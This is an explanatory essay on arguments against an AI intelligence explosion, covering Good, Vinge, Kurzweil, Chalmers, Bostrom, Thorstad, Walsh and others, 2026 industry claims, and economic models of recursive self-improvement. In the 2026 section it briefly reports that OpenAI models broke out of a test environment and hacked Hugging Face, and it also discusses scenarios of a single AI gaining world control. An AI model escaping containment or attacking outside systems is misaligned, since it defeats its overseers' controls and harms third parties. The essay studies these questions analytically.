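# Arguments that the technological Singularity is unlikely, and the role of competition in them

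## What the Singularity claim says and which parts critics deny

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history, caused either by machine intelligence growing beyond human control or understanding, or by humans merging with machines. The idea is older than any general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), and it has had well-known opponents for decades. One was Gordon Moore, although supporters often cite Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips grows exponentially, as evidence for it.

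Critics of the Singularity make different arguments. Some hold that each improvement to AI will be harder to find than the one before, so progress will slow. Others expect rapid progress and deny only that any one system, company or state could get far enough ahead of its competitors to take control of the world. Writers have used "Singularity" for several different predictions, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

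### The main statements of the idea

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technology, though the evidence is second-hand. In a 1958 memoir of von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this pace seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form. The remark is about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

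The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His premises imply that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long each round would take, and an explosion depends on both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks an explosion likely, later addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treats it as a question about growth rates, specifically how much a mind gains when it puts its own cognitive work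 back into improving itself.

The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized the word. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he insisted that "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity"; without it, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He emphasized the limits of prediction. Past a certain point, existing models of the world stop working, and a human author cannot write a convincing character from beyond that point. He also thought that competition made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all.

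Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted the Singularity by extrapolating from trends in technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so capability grows exponentially even though each individual technology eventually levels off and is replaced. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029. By 2045, by his figures, a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all the human brains alive in 2005, and humans would merge with their machines as neural implants did a growing share of their thinking. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

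Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these versions conflict with one another. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman AI and describes life afterwards in some detail, which Vinge thought nobody could do. In Good's version, the trend should turn sharply upward once the machine takes over the research. If the trend stayed smooth and steady after that point, it would be evidence for Kurzweil's version and against Good's.

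### Four claims that can come apart

The popular picture combines four claims, and critics usually attack them one at a time.

The least contested part of the Singularity claim is that AI will improve AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which is then better at building AI. Few critics in 2026 deny that AI already does part of this work, and the dispute is over the rest. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that models have become much stronger at coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically and training can reward the correct ones. He denies that this progress carries over to everything else a system would need to improve itself exponentially. AI agents today run as many copies of the same trained model, so their ideas tend to converge, and something has to supply both variety and a signal of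 which results are good. If people supply these, Salvaggio questions what makes the process *self*-improvement.

A stronger claim is that the loop will accelerate rather than fade. An intelligence explosion usually means recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and soon takes AI far beyond human ability. In slides from 2026, the economist Anton Korinek distinguishes this acceleration from the loop itself: once AI models can train better successors, there is a tipping point beyond which accelerating progress "may occur". Whether it does depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find as research goes on, as Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, explained in November 2026.

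Another claim is that one system, or the project that owns it, will end up controlling the world. This is a prediction about politics and rivalry as much as about computing. Finally, in Kurzweil's version, humans will merge with machines. That could fail because of obstacles in neuroscience or surgery even if AI advanced rapidly, or it could happen slowly without an intelligence explosion.

### Three shapes of growth

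Much of the disagreement over acceleration is about the shape of the curve that describes how AI ability grows over time. The table below shows a hypothetical score for AI ability, which starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year in every column.

| Year | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 | Exponential growth | Finite-time singularity in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.9 |
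| 3 | 5.6 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 148 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 32 | infinite |
| 10 | just under 10 | 1,024 | no value |

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, here one year. It becomes enormous but never reaches infinity, and no date on the curve is special, because the value doubles every year. The S-curve, here a logistic curve, starts out nearly the same way, then slows as it nears a ceiling.

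In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The first takes a year, the second 0.8 years, the third 0.64 years, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Five weeks before the end of that period, the score is about 215,000. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, growth whose equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Nothing physical can be infinite, so the equation must fail before then, when growth runs into limits set by energy, chips or the laws of physics. A model of this kind therefore predicts growth that outruns any fixed doubling time until some limit stops it.

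After two years the values in the three columns are 3.6, 4 and 4.9. Noise in a measure of AI ability could easily hide differences that small, so early data are a poor guide to which curve AI ability is following. Kurzweil says his Singularity is not actually infinite and only looks that way from a limited perspective, so it does not belong in the right-hand column.

### Rejecting one claim and keeping the others

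Suppose human ability is 4 on the imaginary score. On the exponential curve, AI passes human level in the second year and is at 256 times that level by the tenth, even though the doubling time stays constant. The S-curve also passes human level, and if its ceiling were 1,000 instead of 10, it would level off at 250 times human ability. Critics who argue that AI will stay near human level therefore need a reason to think the ceiling is low, because showing that growth must eventually level off is not enough.

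Smith takes roughly this position. He is increasingly sceptical that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about, because at the present steady rate AI "will become superhuman in most domains in a fairly small number of years" anyway. He points out that systems went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians in about three years, and nobody counts that as an explosion. His forecast assumes that the trend holds, which someone who believes in a low ceiling would not accept. Jeff Hawkins, a sceptic who moved from computer design to brain research, made a similar concession. He said that self-improving machines would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, and that "we would end up in the same place", only a little sooner. He concluded that there would be no singularity, but he did not dispute where AI would end up.

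Arguments against the claim about control use a few more terms. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all its rivals combined. If the holder uses that lead to take control and keeps it, the world has a singleton, a single agent or power with lasting control over everything. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, firms or states of comparable power coexist.

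Which of these to expect depends partly on the shape of growth. On the exponential curve, a follower who is always one year behind the leader always has half the leader's score. On the S-curve, the gap nearly closes, and by year 5 the follower has 7.4 and the leader 8.6. On the way to a finite-time singularity, the gap widens sharply, and in year 4 the follower has 17 and the leader 148. This is why people who expect a fast takeoff often expect a singleton too, and why people who expect a slow takeoff tend to find rivalry reassuring.

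However, an intelligence explosion and a single winner could each happen without the other. A leader with a modest advantage might win control without an explosion by cutting its rivals off from chips. Rivals might also copy the leader's methods quickly enough for all of them to accelerate together, leaving several systems far above human level and no singleton. A critic can therefore consistently accept an intelligence explosion but reject a single winner, or reject both and still expect AI that outclasses every human expert.

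### The word in 2026

During 2026 several AI industry leaders said that the Singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so in the 25 July episode of the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" and reports that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

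Altman's meaning is less clear. ABC News defined the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* used a much more demanding definition, the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can predict or control. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautioned that the remark did not confirm that OpenAI had built a system capable of endlessly improving itself, and reported that Altman expects a gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding. Altman described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. Taken literally, this matches the curve in the middle column of the table, which has no special date.

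Altman also does not want the Singularity to produce a single winner. According to Gameblog's *« J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie »* (2026), he proposed to put AI in the hands of the people rather than let one model become a machine god. He was stating his aims as the head of a company with competitors, so this is weak evidence about what will happen, but it shows him declaring the Singularity while rejecting a singleton. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the talk of a singularity as mostly made up.

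Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more explicit. On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. In the text published two days later in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress as a whole, so that humans find it hard to keep up. "The singularity is here", he told the audience, citing evidence from the year: AI contributions to long-standing problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and Anthropic researchers who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. A Reuters account of the lecture, carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026),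 described the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. That is different from progress that is hard to keep up with, which is what most of Clark's examples concern.

Clark quoted Vinge in support but left out the condition Vinge considered essential, that the AI be superhuman. An AI that helps people do science faster could produce a great deal of new technology without being superhuman in the relevant sense, and for Vinge that would be the glut of riches. The economic forecast is also more modest than the word "singularity" suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is ordinary exponential growth, at a little over 9% a year for four years. No economy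 at the technological frontier has sustained that rate, though China came close for three decades while it was catching up.

The looser meaning makes the dispute harder to settle because it sets no threshold and rules out very little. Good's prediction would be wrong if AI took over the design of AI and progress did not speed up, and Kurzweil's would be wrong if its date passed without the predicted change. It is difficult to say what observation in the next few years would require Altman to withdraw his remark, or how much faster science would have to progress before a sceptic had to accept Clark's. Denying that an intelligence explosion has taken place does not contradict Clark, and even a steep rise in scientific output would not answer a critic who objects that no single project will end up in control.

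## Philosophical arguments that self-improvement will not run away

I. J. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. The philosophers David Chalmers, in a 2010 article, and Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), have since tried to specify this, and most philosophical critics of the Singularity argue against one or both of them.

### The arguments for an explosion

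Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

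It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "soon after" cautiously to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

The third premise describes an explosion, and Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose an AI+ can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself. Under the thesis, the new machine is also 10% better at design, so it can produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, 73 generations multiply intelligence by a thousand.

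The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes, so Chalmers separately describes a "speed explosion", in which each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, a finite-time singularity occurs in year 4. He accepts that the laws of physics would stop this process, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

In Bostrom's version, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power (the design effort going into it, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence). Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom expects a "crossover", after which the AI itself supplies most of the effort. Optimization power then rises in proportion to intelligence, so growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays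 constant. Bostrom also has a model in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Both arguments therefore depend on how much additional improvement a given gain in intelligence produces. Few philosophers discussed this point at first. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered perhaps the most promising place to resist his argument.

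### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny.

His first reason is that this is an extraordinary claim, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Very fast growth usually ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion must therefore show that today's rapid growth will keep its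 pace across several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's other reasons are mechanisms that could slow self-improvement. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because the easy ones are found first and each new one takes longer. He gives drugs, crops and computer chips as examples. He argues that AIs doing research would also face this slowdown, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who is working on it.

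Another argument is that bottlenecks would limit self-improvement. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, but not the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits constrain hardware too, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

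Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

The mechanisms are real, but how strongly they support Thorstad's conclusion depends on numbers that he does not supply. A bottleneck in a tenth of the work caps the speed-up at tenfold, while one in a thousandth of the work caps it at a thousandfold. The effect of rising difficulty also depends on how fast it rises. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condensed the paper, pointed out that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, provided that the research effort coming from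 AI grows faster than the difficulty. Economists can state the exact condition for this, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for the Singularity already use models that include diminishing research productivity.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom is harder to answer. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

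Bostrom gives several grounds for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could tidy up a digital copy of a brain once they had one, feed a system more data, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Reading the whole Library of Congress might help an AI, but humanity already has that library, and it "has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might be enough, or that a system might turn its general reasoning on itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

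The most serious objection is to the model in which recalcitrance falls. Bostrom justifies this model by supposing that capability doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But chip makers kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing their research effort, and adding transistors did not increase intelligence proportionally. Thorstad thinks the record suggests that recalcitrance rises, in which case Bostrom's equation would not give even exponential growth.

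Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof and have not met it, so people should give the hypothesis a low probability. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His argument depends on treating an explosion as the extraordinary claim. The same commenter disputed that, citing an analysis by David Roodman in which long-run economic growth has followed a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. If so, further acceleration would continue an old pattern.

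Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case. They ask why anyone should find proportionality more likely than diminishing returns, but they also think proportionality is less outlandish than it first appears. A 10% gain in one system's intelligence could lead to further gains indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for a different system, and this could take years of trial and error. Proportionality also has to hold only for enough steps to reach AI++.

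Some readers also objected that Thorstad treats two predictions as one: a takeoff within days or months, and a slower one that keeps accelerating. The objection is partly right. His appeal to a low starting probability works well against Bostrom, who thinks a takeoff lasting between minutes and years is highly likely, but less well against Chalmers, who allows that it could take decades.

This reflects a disagreement about what counts as a singularity. One commenter asked why the growth had to last more than a few days, since history would change as soon as humans stopped being the most intelligent agents. Thorstad replied that acceleration that soon ends resembles population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter's standard is much easier to meet, because an AI could surpass human intelligence without any acceleration.

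### How fast the returns would have to fall

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, expressed the idea of diminishing returns as an equation. In a post at the start of 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he looked at chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. The ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine will be only slightly better at designing the next one. He therefore modeled the rate of improvement as proportional to log I, where I is the machine's intelligence.

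The table compares his assumption with two others. In each column the machine starts with an intelligence (I) of 10 and at first gains 1 unit a year. Its rate of improvement then changes in proportion to log I, I or I squared.

| Year | Rate proportional to log I | Rate proportional to I | Rate proportional to I squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 100 |
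| 10 | 21.8 | 27.2 | infinite |
| 20 | 36 | 74 | no value |
| 50 | 90 | 1,484 | no value |
| 100 | 197 | about 220,000 | no value |

Growth runs away only in the right-hand column, where the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Bostrom's model with falling recalcitrance grows in this way. In the middle column every doubling takes 6.9 years, which is exponential growth. Whether that looks like an explosion depends on the rate, and Felten's example of exponential growth that isn't explosive is a savings account that pays 1% interest. In the left-hand column the first doubling takes 8.6 years and the second 13.7, so growth is barely faster than linear.

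In all three columns, the machine improves itself and gains more units per year as it becomes more intelligent. Good's premises are therefore true even in the column without an intelligence explosion, which is why Felten rejected Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

Chess is weaker evidence for the left-hand column than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a 2016 paper by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, makes the general point that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Machine design, unlike chess, has no agreed scale. Bales and colleagues add that if levels of intelligence can only be ranked, like finishing places in a race, then it makes no sense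 to call one gain proportional to another. That would undermine Chalmers's thesis, but it would equally undermine Felten's formula and Thorstad's claim that intelligence lags behind computing power, since both also depend on a numerical scale.

Under more pessimistic assumptions than Felten's, growth levels off. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence, however many times it improves itself. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, reaches a similar ceiling by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then make a version 40% more intelligent than itself. That version could make one a further 19% more intelligent, and the gains would keep shrinking, adding up to a single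 doubling. Naam's calculation assumes that each generation has the same amount of time and hardware to work with.

Real software sometimes behaves like this. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving.

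Roman Yampolskiy nevertheless thinks a Singularity is more likely than Walsh does. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... keep getting smaller, but their total eventually exceeds any number. That is correct, but the total grows too slowly to support an explosion on its own. It reaches ten times the first improvement only at generation 12,367, and twenty times only after about 272 million generations. Such growth would look explosive only if the generations became shorter very quickly, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Yampolskiy also replies that a system might get better at finding important improvements, so that returns do not diminish at all. This is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

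Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies diminishing returns to Bostrom's own equation. Let optimization power rise with intelligence, as Bostrom does, but let recalcitrance rise with it too:

rate of improvement = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here a, b, c and d are positive constants. As I becomes large, b and d become negligible and the rate approaches a/c, so I grows linearly instead of explosively. Sebastian Benthall calls this a reason to take recalcitrance seriously, but not a decisive one, because the equation does not show that recalcitrance will rise.

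### Ability at a task and ability to improve

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he argued that its growth would not run away. One of his strongest arguments, he thinks, is that believers in the Singularity confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, but it had taken people hard work to improve the algorithms, which had not improved themselves. Humans have the same limitation, since learning a particular skill is much easier than learning how to learn.

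Yampolskiy thinks this is probably the best objection to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successor if improvement is possible. This answers Walsh only for a system that already surpasses people in every field, and leaves open whether AI that is superhuman at some tasks will become superhuman at AI research. Walsh's factual claim is also dated, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors.

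Two of Walsh's other arguments are less persuasive. One is that speed is different from intelligence: a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. A better reply is that the speed explosion begins with a machine that can already do AI research as well as a person, and running that machine faster would produce more research. Walsh's argument does work against people who expect faster chips alone to turn a weak AI into a strong one.

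Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one part of a spectrum that runs upward from cockroaches. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. But a laptop is universal in the same sense, so universality is not enough to make something capable of research. The tipping point, if there is one, is where a machine becomes good enough at AI research to keep self-improvement going. Walsh is right that nobody has shown that humans are smart enough to build such a machine, or that the first superhuman AI would be one.

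### Minds that depend on the outside world

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, but they expected science to slow down because of what they called the "complexity brake". As quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as researchers learn more about it.

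In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that a singularity does not require this understanding, since scanning makes it possible to simulate systems that nobody understands. Developers have since avoided the problem in a different way, by training large neural networks on data without a detailed theory of the brain or of what the networks learn. The complexity brake, at least in the form Allen and Greaves gave it, has therefore done little to slow AI so far. Walsh's more general version is harder to dismiss. He argues that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to improve further could get harder even faster. Allen and Greaves were in any case disputing when a singularity would happen, and in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they allow that one "might one day occur".

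François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader argument in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). According to the essay's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people's surroundings limit what they can do more than their brains do. He also offers what he calls a purely empirical argument, which Mind Matters (2018) reproduces. None of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet infers that a single brain cannot do so in a lifetime, because otherwise someone would have.

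That conclusion applies to one mind working alone, but developers can run many copies of an AI and give them most of what civilization has written down. If civilization is what creates new intelligence, as Chollet suggests, a large population of AIs with access to the same knowledge might create it too. His view that intelligence belongs to a situation is also only partly right. Human achievements have multiplied while human brains have changed little, which supports him, but a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn algebra, so the brain matters too.

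Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but argues that no system exists in isolation and that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. An AI that could think of experiments a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the results. Like Thorstad's version, this is a reason to expect the process to slow down, but not at any particular level.

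Benthall offers a more exact account of why a mind needs the outside world. He takes prediction to be part of any intelligence worth the name, and treats it as Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. Such a reasoner could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
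- It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data.
- It could get more informative data, which has no known limit but requires contact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system would not get very far by rewriting its own code, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data. This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent overnight without outside resources. It is a weaker argument against runaway improvement at an AI company, which continually buys chips and collects data. As Benthall acknowledges, how hard it is to get hardware and data depends on the system's environment.

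### Limits and attempted proofs

Walsh's remaining arguments concern limits that no machine could overcome. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others may emerge from complexity, like the apparent cap of 100 to 250 on the number of stable relationships in a human social group. There are also computational limits. No program can solve certain problems, and the computing requirements of others grow so quickly that even exponentially better computers cannot keep up. Yampolskiy accepts that there are limits but answers that they may be far above anything a machine would reach in practice. He also argues that a system can count as superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

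Yampolskiy is right about this, and Walsh partly concedes it. Walsh writes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but also little reason to think the limit is far above it. Without evidence that the limit is low, an argument from limits rules out only infinite intelligence, which Chalmers had already given up.

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper comes nearest to a proof of impossibility. If a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be just as capable as the agent it produces.

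The proof counts everything a program could ever become as something it can already do. By the same reasoning, a student who passes an exam after a year of study has learned nothing, because the student was able to pass it from the start. Under this definition the program has not improved, but it still solves the problem, and it may solve later problems much faster.

Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Matthew Mahoney that the information in a self-improving program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. This limit seriously restricts a closed system, but it doesn't apply to a program that takes in data from outside. After reviewing all these obstacles, Yampolskiy concludes that any upper bounds are probably very far away.

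None of these arguments shows that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The arguments from limits and closed systems rule out only extreme versions of the idea, which its more careful defenders do not hold. The arguments from diminishing returns and bottlenecks show that there will be no explosion if returns fall quickly enough, but philosophers cannot determine by argument alone how quickly they fall. Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom shows only that the two best-known arguments for an explosion do not establish it. Yampolskiy describes his list of obstacles as almost identical to Walsh's, yet Walsh thinks a Singularity improbable and Yampolskiy leans towards expecting one.

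## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Economists study how quickly the returns to research fall, and since 2017 several have adapted their growth models to AI that does research. These models give an exact condition for runaway progress. Researchers can compare this condition with data, although the estimates so far are rough.

### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software each month. Then

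rate of improvement in A = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work, which is known as the parallelization penalty. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional improvement per month:

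growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, R is constant and the growth rate of A falls as A rises. The number of human researchers has grown, which has prevented this slowdown. When research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the effort does. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort put into it.

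Now suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Each time A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant c. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades, even though the AI never stops improving itself. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

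Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and there is no parallelization penalty, so λ is 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 4 | 32 |
| Fifth | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| Total for ten doublings | 13.2 | 40 | 4,092 |

With r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If no limit intervened, any number of doublings would fit into about 14 months. With r = 0.5, the work quadruples each time while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take just over a year with r = 2 and 341 years with r = 0.5.

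Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder is not enough to show that self-improvement would fade. He would also need to show that the required work more than doubles each time software quality doubles.

The example assumes that AI does all the research, that software twice as good is worth exactly twice as many researchers, that improvements take effect immediately, and that researchers never get in one another's way. If researchers did get in one another's way, so that λ was 0.5 and β was 0.25, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the last and the whole process would last 25 months. The example also treats r as constant. It cannot stay constant forever, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much, but if r stayed at 2 for ten doublings and then collapsed, the software would still be a thousand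 times better than at the start.

Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year before progress slows. They guess that the best AI systems were improving by a similar amount each year when they wrote, though with the help of more and better chips.

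### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured software progress by the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, and research effort by the number of researchers in the field.

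The table gives Epoch's central estimates for five fields. Linear programming means finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and satisfiability means checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The right-hand column shows what each estimate would imply under the assumptions of the worked example.

| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
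| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

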